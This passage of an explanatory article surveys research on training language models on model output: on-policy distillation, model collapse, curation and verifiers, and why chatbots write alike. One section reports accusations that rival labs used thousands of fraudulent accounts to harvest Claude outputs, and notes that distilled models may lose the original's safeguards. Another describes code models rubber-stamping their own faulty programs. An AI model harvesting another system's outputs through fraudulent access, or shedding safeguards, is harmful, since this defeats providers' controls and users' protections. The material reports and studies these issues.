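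Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the method with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model did the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher model gave especially low scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that followed from what the student had already written.

The method can take far less computation than reinforcement learning or ordinary imitation. According to figures from Qwen3's developers that the company quotes, one student scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary imitation. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In the company's own version of the experiment, about 77,000 prompts raised its student's score from 60% to 70%. It had estimated that ordinary imitation would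 need 2 million for the same gain. It put the saving in computation at 9 to 30 times, depending on whether the teacher's written answers already existed. The Chinese developers of MiMo and GLM-5 have since adopted the method too.

On-policy distillation also plateaus, and the teacher's test scores don't predict when. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained R1's 1.5B student with two teachers that had similar mathematics scores. One was R1's 7B student, which scored slightly higher, and the other was JustRL-1.5B, the same 1.5B student after further reinforcement learning. The student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and JustRL when JustRL was its teacher, but didn't improve at all with the 7B teacher. Li and colleagues explain that the 7B model had learned from the same data as the student and had nothing new to teach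 it, whereas JustRL had acquired new abilities.

They then reversed the roles and used JustRL as the student. Training it towards its own earlier version wiped out everything it had gained from reinforcement learning, as one would expect. Training it towards the 7B model, which scored slightly higher than JustRL, had almost exactly the same effect. A student can therefore get worse by imitating a better teacher.

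The two models also need similar reasoning habits. Li and colleagues compared the tokens to which each model gave the highest probability at every step. The overlap rose from 72% to 91% in a successful run but hardly changed in failed runs. Part of the reason, as Song and Zheng explain, is that the usual score applies only to tokens the student writes. If the teacher would have used a word that the student almost never produces, the student learns that its choice was poor but gets little help finding the better one.

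Ordinary imitation doesn't have this weakness, so the two methods work well together. Li and colleagues first trained a student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers and then used on-policy distillation, which gave better results than on-policy distillation alone. Using prompts from the teacher's own training also helped, but made the student's output less varied. Standard on-policy distillation can reduce variety even without those prompts, according to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. The paper's method adds an ordinary imitation target wherever the teacher's predictions are uncertain, which raised the share of mathematics problems a 4B student solved within eight attempts by about five points.

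Very long answers remain difficult because the teacher's guidance also gets worse. Li and colleagues got the best results with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, while training became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000. They also had the teacher take over some of the student's long solutions partway through. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens the advantage was only 2 points. By then the student had written text that the teacher would seldom produce itself, so the teacher was little better than the student at continuing it.

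### Students that outperform their teachers

A student model trained to imitate a teacher may still outperform it if the training also draws on information that no single answer from the teacher contains.

A student can outperform its teachers by averaging out their mistakes. Suppose many teachers answer questions with six possible answers. On each question, 40% choose the right answer and the rest are spread evenly over the five wrong ones. A student that learns these proportions gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each wrong one 12%, so it will always be right if it always chooses the most probable answer. *Transcendence* (2024) demonstrated this kind of effect with a chess model that played better than the people whose games it had learned from. Averaging can also remove some of a single teacher's random mistakes. R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 79.8% to 86.7% when its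 developers took a majority vote over repeated answers. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the teachers share.

A student can also have knowledge that its teacher lacks. In a 2023 OpenAI study of "weak-to-strong generalisation", GPT-4 trained on labels from a much weaker model and became more accurate than that model. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' runs, students also predicted text better than their teachers. Their formula can't describe these cases, because its second term is always positive, which keeps the student's loss above the teacher's. It may still be a good guide for typical students, since its predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

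A student can also surpass its teacher by learning from comparisons between answers. Suppose quality could be measured on a single scale, on which the student's answers score 6 and two weaker models' answers score 5 and 2. Imitating the answers that score 5 would make the student worse, but comparing them with those that score 2 shows what better answers have that worse ones lack. A student that moves further in that direction may get beyond 6. This idea became known as delta learning in 2025. OLMo 3's preference pairs worked this way, and they still raised its scores when further imitation no longer did. The single scale is a simplification, and the difference between two weak models' answers won't point towards better answers for every kind of prompt.

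The teacher can even be a copy of the student. Song and Zheng describe methods in which the copy's prompt includes the correct solution or feedback on a failed attempt. With this information, the copy can predict better next steps, and the student learns to make similar predictions without it. These methods don't need a stronger model, but somebody has to supply the solution or feedback.

### What companies think rivals' outputs are worth

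Developers have a commercial reason to want a better model's output, and in 2026 American companies complained publicly that competitors were collecting output from their models. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that imitation is a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but complained that competitors could use it to acquire abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently.

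The alleged targets fit the experiments on what makes a good training set. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* breaks down Anthropic's figures by company:

| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for use in reward models, rewrites of politically sensitive queries |
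| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the coordination of several tasks |

The models distilled from R1 trained on 800,000 samples. According to Anthropic, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. If so, MiniMax evidently thought the newer model's answers were worth having.

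OpenAI made a similar complaint in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese developers had moved on from copying written-out reasoning to combining synthetic data, data cleaning and preference training. The article also notes that many people accuse the American companies of training on other people's work without permission.

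Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of an even larger campaign. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the dispute in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The article's rebuttal came from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the American leaders.

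The dispute widened in September. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of a report on the website The Hacker News, mentions 151 million exchanges in a campaign attributed to Alibaba. Some of the alleged methods, such as buying users' conversations from resellers, didn't require an Anthropic account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying from resellers as much harder to stop than direct collection, and reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models.

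These accusations show that American companies consider their models' answers valuable, but the accusers are interested parties. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) points out that Anthropic has long supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a model gained from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* covers an official US advisory of 8 September and Anthropic's figures, and notes that neither measures how widespread the practice is in China.

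Anthropic also warned that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Whether they do depends on the prompts a developer collects. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations contained enough refusals for the imitation models of 2023 to learn from, but a collection of only coding tasks would contain few.

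## What happens over many rounds of training on model output

A student can become the teacher of another model, whose output then trains the next one. Researchers who study this process often start with a bell curve, which is much simpler than a chat model, and fit it to data again and again.

### Repeated copying in its simplest form

Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people and describes them with a normal distribution (a bell curve), which needs only two numbers, the mean and the variance, a measure of spread. She throws the measurements away, draws 100 imaginary heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, measures spread around the sample's own average. A sample always lies a little closer to its own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is on average 1% too small. After 100 rounds, the expected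 fraction of the original variance is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that the spread still shrinks to zero when this bias is corrected to keep the expected variance constant. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The variance shrinks in a typical run, but a few runs with a very large variance keep the average up. The mean also drifts and settles at a different value in each run, so all the imaginary people in a run end up the same height, but that height varies randomly between runs.

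Words disappear in a similar way. Imagine a model that only records how often each word occurs in a text and writes the next text by drawing words at those rates. If a rare word happens not to come up in one round, its rate becomes zero and it can't return. Suresh and colleagues showed that a word that occurs λ times in the original text is still in use after k rounds with a probability of at least about

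1 − exp(−λ/k).

A word that occurs ten times has a 63% chance of surviving ten rounds but only a 9.5% chance of surviving 100. A word that occurs 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 rounds. Even common options can vanish after enough rounds. If 20% of texts take one side of a question and the rest take the other, the minority view eventually disappears in 80% of runs and takes over in the other 20%.

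In *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each model only on the previous model's output and called the resulting decline model collapse. *Nature* published a later version of their work in 2024. They tested simple distributions, image generators and OPT, a language model from Meta. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) summarises the result as an early stage, in which errors accumulate, and a late stage, in which rare events disappear for good. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers must keep adding fresh human data.

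Later work has qualified that warning. According to Suresh and colleagues, the number of rounds before a bell curve collapses grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so with a very large dataset, collapse should take very many rounds. But they call the distributions they studied almost toy-like, and their result assumes that each round's model fits its data nearly perfectly. Language models also make other kinds of mistakes, and small models can deteriorate within ten rounds.

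### Replacing old data or adding to it

In all these examples, each round's output replaces the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the new data is added to the old instead. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and they then trained a new model either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original.

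When each round's output replaced the earlier training data, the loss on held-out stories rose over the rounds for every model. By the eighth round, the largest model was writing sentences such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk." When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed the same or fell. Adding data also gave the models more text to learn from, so the researchers ran a control in which the dataset grew just as fast but contained only new output. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. The original data doesn't have to be written by humans for accumulation to prevent this decline, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories.

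A simple mathematical model explains the difference. The task is to estimate the numbers w in y = x·w + noise, and each round's data comes from the previous round's estimate. Take the expected squared error of the first estimate as 1. With replacement, each round adds a new, independent error of the same size, so the total after n rounds is n. With accumulation, the newest data is only 1/n of the whole in round n. Its error moves the estimate only 1/n as far and adds 1/n² to the squared error, so the total is

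1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. In the control condition, where a growing dataset contains only new output, round n adds 1/n.

| Round | Replacement | Growing dataset, only new output | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.645 |

The original data makes up only 1% of the accumulated total by round 100, but the error hardly grows any more.

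Whether accumulation prevents model collapse depends on how collapse is defined. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a growing error as collapse only if it has no upper limit. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, count any lasting rise above the starting error, and by that standard the same mathematical model collapses even with accumulation. Accumulation also worked less well for pictures of faces. The error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear, though the generated faces continued to vary in major features.

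Pretraining is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it, because old web pages remain when chatbots write new ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, presumably as human and model-written text accumulated together. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) also describes keeping some of the human data as a simple remedy, because model output tends to leave out rare content.

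Post-training is closer to replacing human data with model output. InstructGPT learned from paid raters' answers, while OLMo 3 Think learned mostly from other models' answers. But many of the prompts still came from people, the teachers were strong reasoning models, and the developers filtered what they wrote. The replacement experiments had none of these safeguards, so we can't use them to predict how fast a chain of chat models would decline, or whether it would.

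### Synthetic text in pretraining

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of synthetic text at a much larger scale. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. A Mistral chat model with 7 billion parameters made most of the synthetic text. It rewrote some web pages in clear, encyclopaedic English, turned others into questions and answers, and wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. The researchers compared the models' loss on a varied collection of English text.

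| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Only rewritten pages | No significant advantage |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, for large datasets |
| Only textbooks | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

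A more detailed search found that the best share of rewritten pages was around 30%. The figure is approximate because the search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% for small models and datasets, and rose with scale. *It's All Training* (2026) has since presented a recipe for language models that uses only synthetic text.

The rewritten pages probably did better because they kept the content of pages that people had written, while the textbooks relied on what the Mistral model had learned. The comparison also favours rewriting because the web text was unfiltered and rewriting cleans it up. A developer who already filters web pages as heavily as OLMo 3's developer did may gain less. Using a larger model to rewrite pages didn't always help. Pages rewritten by a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters were more useful than those from the 3-billion-parameter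 version, but encyclopaedic rewrites from the 70-billion-parameter version were worse than those from the 8-billion-parameter one.

Synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text, as the theory of model collapse would predict. Yet models did better with some synthetic text added, even though web text had the widest vocabulary and its word frequencies were closest to those of the test collection. When the researchers extrapolated their results to unlimited data and model size, every mixture of web and synthetic text had a lower estimated loss than web text alone.

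That conflicts with *Strong Model Collapse*, a 2024 paper by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. According to Kang and colleagues, it found that even 1% synthetic data could lead to collapse, based on theory and on experiments with a 124-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories. The larger study is better evidence about pretraining on rewritten web pages, but its results for textbooks are closer to the pessimistic predictions. It also covers only one round, so it can't show what would happen if the resulting models rewrote web pages to train later models.

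### What selection does to variety

People rarely train on everything a model writes. Users share the answers they like, and developers keep the ones that score well. Damien Ferbach and colleagues analysed the long-term effect of this selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). In their theory, a person sees several answers and picks one, with each answer's probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward, a measure of how much people like it. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The next model trains on the chosen answers.

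If the person chooses from a large number of answers, an answer's share p of the model's output changes in one round to

p′ = p × exp(r) / (average of exp(r) over all the answers).

Suppose the model at first gives answers A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. Each round then doubles the odds of A. After ten rounds the odds are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, although a person who saw one of each would still choose B a third of the time. If people choose from only two answers at a time, the same preference leads to odds of about 42 to 1 after ten rounds.

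After t rounds, an answer's share is proportional to its original share times exp(t × r). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same ideal solution if its penalty coefficient β is 1/t. Ten rounds of selection therefore correspond to training with β = 0.1, and each further round is like lowering the penalty. Both methods carry much the same risk of over-optimisation, so a slight preference for long answers can become a strong one.

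Over many rounds, the average reward rises towards its maximum, and only the answers with the highest reward remain. If two answers start equally common and one has a 10% advantage in each round, the odds in its favour reach 117 to 1 after 50 rounds. Two answers with exactly equal rewards could both survive in theory, but with a finite sample one may disappear by chance, as rare words do. This loss of variety may contribute to the sameness of today's chatbots, though there are other possible causes.

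Mixing in human data limits the loss of variety. Suppose half of the training text in every round is human writing that contains A and B equally often, and the other half is selected output. A's share then settles at 64% instead of approaching 100%. If only a tenth is human writing, A's share settles at about 90%.

### When several models learn from one another

Ferbach and colleagues studied one model that learns only from itself and from people with a fixed taste. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) adds a second model with its own users. Each model trains on a mixture of real data, unselected output and output that people have selected, and some of the output comes from the other model. Training on more selected output makes users happier when there is only one model, but when there are two, an increase in one model's share can leave either model's users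 less happy.

One reason is that the two models' users can want different things. If the data selected for one model includes answers chosen by the other model's users, adding more of it may push the model away from what its own users want. OLMo 3's filter for Chinese political values was a precaution against this.

Selection can also do harm indirectly, even when it favours what users want. Suppose one model writes captions and another turns them into pictures, which the caption model then trains on. People always choose the clearer captions, which makes the captions one point clearer but also one point less detailed. The less detailed captions produce vaguer pictures, and training on those pictures lowers the captions' clarity by two points. Overall, the captions become one point less clear.

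Zhang and colleagues proved that more selection improves a model under two conditions. The selected data must move the model closely enough in the direction its users want, and the other model's influence must not distort that movement too much. The proof also assumes that the loss functions are well-behaved and that the models eventually converge, which enough real data guarantees. It covers only small changes in the amount of selected data, so it doesn't show that every amount is safe.

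They tested the conflict of tastes with two image generators that began with the same 25,000 real pictures. One model's simulated users preferred warm colours, and the other's preferred cool ones. The researchers increased the selected share of the warm model's training data from 50% to 60%. This helped the warm model in the settings where at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered the reward in a setting where more of it did. The exact threshold depends on the set-up. The cool model also influenced the warm one less when the cool model relied more on the warm model's output.

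A test with language models gave a less dramatic result. One small Qwen model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts, but each trained only on data from the other's task. Each improved on the kind of text it had trained on and hardly changed on its own task. A company that selects good answers for one purpose may therefore have little effect on a model that people use for another.

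### Checking the output in every round

Besides preferences, a selector may have knowledge that the model lacks. Yi and colleagues studied this case with a verifier, a person or program that accepts or rejects each output before the next model trains on it. Their theory again uses the problem of estimating w from noisy data. The verifier has its own rough estimate of w and rejects data points that are too far from what this estimate predicts. It never reveals the estimate, only whether it accepts each point.

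Early gains are possible because a model trained on little data has large random errors. The verifier rejects the outputs these errors make least plausible, so the next estimate of w varies less from one training sample to another. Filtering also adds a bias if the verifier judges outputs against a wrong value of w. The model improves as long as the reduction in random error exceeds the bias and each round has enough accepted data.

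Over many rounds, the model moves towards the verifier's idea of w, whether or not that is correct. If each round has so much data that chance hardly matters, the remaining distance shrinks like this:

distance after k rounds ≤ ρᵏ × distance at the start,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the true value is 10, the verifier believes it is 11, the first model estimates 7, and each round leaves exactly 80% of the distance to 11.

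| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8.95 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 9.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10.57 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 10.95 | 0.95 |

The model is almost perfect after six rounds, then gets worse as it picks up the verifier's error. If it had started at 15, it would have improved in every round and stopped at 11. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends. With a perfect verifier, the model converges to the truth, but only after many rounds, because each round of yes-or-no answers passes on only some of the verifier's information.

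Yi and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. They trained their first image generator on only 500 real images. The verifier, a network trained on 60,000, selected the most realistic 10% of the output for each digit, and they retrained the generator on those. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17, close to the 17.56 of one trained directly on all 60,000 images. Without a verifier, quality fell sharply. With verifiers trained on fewer images, quality plateaued earlier or even declined.

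The generator trained on only the original 500 real images, but it benefited from the other 59,500 through the verifier's selections. This is why a model can appear to improve itself by training on its own output. The final images were still less varied than real ones because the verifier disproportionately rejected the kinds of digits that the generator drew poorly.

Researchers had a small language model summarise news articles, scored its summaries by the words they shared with human-written ones, and retrained it on the best 12.5%. Over 15 rounds, its score rose at first and then levelled off. Without this selection, the score only fluctuated around its starting point, so unfiltered retraining doesn't always cause a visible collapse within 15 rounds. The selection added information from the human summaries, but many open-ended requests to a chatbot have no such reference answer.

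### Code models that review their own code

A company could try to avoid paying for an outside verifier by having the model check its own output. Song and colleagues tested this with four code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. Some filters were fixed checks, which accepted programs that compiled or that weren't too short or repetitive. Others used the model's own predictions, keeping either the quarter of its programs that were most predictable to it or the quarter for which it rated the word "good" most likely relative to "bad".

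The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval+ before the slash and MBPP+ after it. For each model, it shows the fixed check and the form of self-review that did best on HumanEval+.

| Model | Before training | No review | Fixed check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
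| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model got much worse with every kind of review. Self-review gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, and two models did best on MBPP+ with no review. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but these scores alone don't show that their fixed checks worked better than self-review.

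The stronger evidence against self-review comes from the programs each filter accepted. In the fifth round, 33.4% of the Qwen model's programs ran successfully without any review. Of the programs that passed the compile check, 89.8% ran, compared with only 32.0% of those that passed self-review. When the model judged its programs as good or bad, its scores for the accepted ones rose over the rounds while its results on the exercises fell, a pattern the researchers describe as rubber-stamping.

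They also proved what happens in the extreme case. If the model would write a program c with probability p(c) and accepts it with probability r(c), the accepted programs have the distribution

q(c) = p(c) r(c) / Σ p(c′) r(c′),

where the sum runs over all possible programs. If r is the same for everything the model is likely to write, it cancels out and q equals p. The review then has no effect on training, however confident the model is in its verdicts.

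Small differences between the filters may be due to chance, since the robustness tests used only one run per condition. With the compile check, the Qwen model kept 23.0% of its original score on HumanEval, an easier version of HumanEval+. The model kept 4.1% when about 5% of the check's decisions were reversed at random, but 25.7% when about 20% were reversed. A less reliable check shouldn't give better results, so the scores probably vary a lot from run to run. In another test, replacing 5% of the filtered output with fresh, verified code didn't help.

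The failure of the compile check fits Yi and colleagues' theory. Python's compiler can check whether a program follows the rules of the language, but it has no information about the program's task. A model that trains on whatever compiles can get better at writing valid programs while getting worse at solving the exercises. To correct that, the check would have to run each program on test cases and compare the results with the right answers.

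## Why different chatbots write alike

Selection can narrow what one model writes, but it doesn't explain why models from rival companies share the same habits. Short stories are one example. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five plain prompts for stories, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo Think. Each model answered every prompt 1,000 times.

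Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. The other words were the names Mara and Elara and six occupations, including clockmaker, librarian and baker. Claude called 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The total was bound to be high because the researchers chose the 11 words for being common in these stories, but the words' rarity everywhere else needs explaining.

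### The search for Elias

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the words in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, in amateur fiction from Reddit, and in OLMo 3's training data. The table shows how often four of the words occur per million words.

| Text | Elias | Mara | Elara | Lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published novels | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's web text | 4.0 | 8.7 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
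| Stories in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 21.7 | 108 | 10.1 |
| Stories by OLMo | 893 | 85 | 6,626 | 1,959 |
| Stories by GPT | 899 | 10,718 | 110 | 1,328 |
| Stories by Gemini | 10,752 | 0.5 | 153 | 3,868 |
| Stories by Claude | 9 | 48 | 3 | 9,012 |

The fairest comparison is between OLMo's stories and its own training data, because the other developers keep theirs secret. "Elara" appeared about 60 times as often in OLMo's stories as in the stories in its post-training data, and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often. The models also differ more than the overall figure of 88.3% suggests. All four often write about lighthouses, but Gemini tends to use the name Elias, GPT tends to use Mara, OLMo tends to use Elara, and Claude seldom uses any of these names.

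OLMo 3's post-training data contains 78,958 stories, and about 3.8% of them include one of the 11 words. Many of the rest are fan fiction, crude humour or adult material. The share with one of the words rises from 3.0% in the demonstrations to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This rise does not show that raters or AI judges favoured lighthouse stories, because the count included only the preferred answer from each pair, and the rejected answers may contain just as many lighthouses. The stories in the three stages also come from different collections, and the share varies between collections from under 2% to over 20%.

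So the words' frequency in the data doesn't explain the habit. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment training, which teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, makes harmless stories, such as those about lighthouse keepers, the safest choice. They didn't test this idea.

Gizmodo correctly reported this as a theory, but other accounts go further than the evidence. According to a summary by the news site AInauten, the Guardian columnist Arwa Mahdawi treats the stories as a warning of model collapse. But the study compared four current models, not successive generations trained on one another's output. It uses the term "mode collapse", which means that a model keeps giving the same few answers, whatever the cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) credits Hamilton and Mimno with tracing the pattern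 to its source in 3,053 training stories. But finding the words in those stories doesn't show that the stories caused the pattern. Testing that would require training OLMo again without those stories.

Future models could still learn the habit from chatbot text on the web. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, a character of that name now appears in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites, where the next web crawl can pick up the name.

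### How similar the answers are

Lighthouses might be peculiar to stories, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of requests in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and had each of more than 70 models answer every chosen question 50 times. Their main results cover 25 of these models. They compared answers by using a network to turn each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and answers to unrelated questions usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

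For 79% of model and question combinations, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success. When the researchers plotted the models' metaphors for time, they saw two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

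*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined these results using many of the original answers. The researchers used three methods to group the time metaphors, which gave 4, 5 and 42 groups. They then had a chat model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, weaving in only 3.3%, and many other comparisons in a few answers each. The original description of two groups was therefore wrong, but for this prompt the correction makes the answers look more uniform. Time was also an unusually favourable example, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested with newer models.

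Their more important objection is about the similarity scores. Two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will always be more alike than answers to unrelated questions. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the share, so answering the same question doesn't explain all of the similarity.

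The original study also had no human answers to the same questions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a model that does so may be copying them faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from crowd workers in a small pilot, but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from chatbots. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the text they criticised, describing the two groups as a feature of the plot and saying that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

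In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared how similar models' answers are with how similar people's answers are. They gave 23 open models 390 prompts in 13 languages, taken from an older collection in which about three people had answered each prompt. Answers from two different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.857 for two answers from the same model. Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in every language except Basque.

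Three people per prompt is a small sample, and the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues checked that length didn't explain the repetition within a single model, but they didn't repeat the check across different models. Their results suggest that different models' answers are moderately more alike than different people's. The similarity also extends beyond prose. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families took a test in which they had to list words as unrelated to one another as possible, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common answers from all three families.

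### Four possible causes

A model can repeat itself without resembling other models. Gemini often uses the name Elias and GPT often uses Mara, which makes each model predictable but also makes the two easier to tell apart. For different models to become alike, something must change them in the same way.

One possible reason chatbots write alike is that their base models learned from shared web text. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that base models already have favourite answers and that post-training only brings them out. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general demonstrations and 30 metaphors that taught it the form "[topic] is a [something]". None of these examples mentioned the five test topics, but the model still developed a clear favourite for four of them without any preference training. They also report that suitable prompts make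 base models converge in a similar way without further training.

They then added one training example for each topic. When the example used the model's most common comparison for that topic, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When the example compared the topic to food, the model did not adopt the comparison. After training on an example comparing time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48 of 100 answers.

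Fortier and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can strengthen a habit but not introduce one. Their results don't quite support this, because the model did learn an implausible comparison when they repeated the example five to seven times, which is less than 1% of the training set. A teacher's favourite phrase could easily be that common. A base model's habits may also come partly from other chatbots, whose output is now common on the web.

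Shared synthetic data is therefore the second possible cause, especially since developers often use the same few teacher models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each stage of training for three versions of OLMo 3. They scored how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged the results over 15 tasks, and expressed each change as a share of the base model's variety.

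| Version | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think's demonstrations came mainly from two teachers, while Instruct's came from a wider mixture. Instruct started from the Think model already trained on the two teachers' answers, and its broader demonstrations restored some of the lost variety, so the choice of demonstrations matters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that training on demonstrations can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. But Think and Instruct ended up about equally varied, and the experiment didn't test whether models with different teachers resemble one another less.

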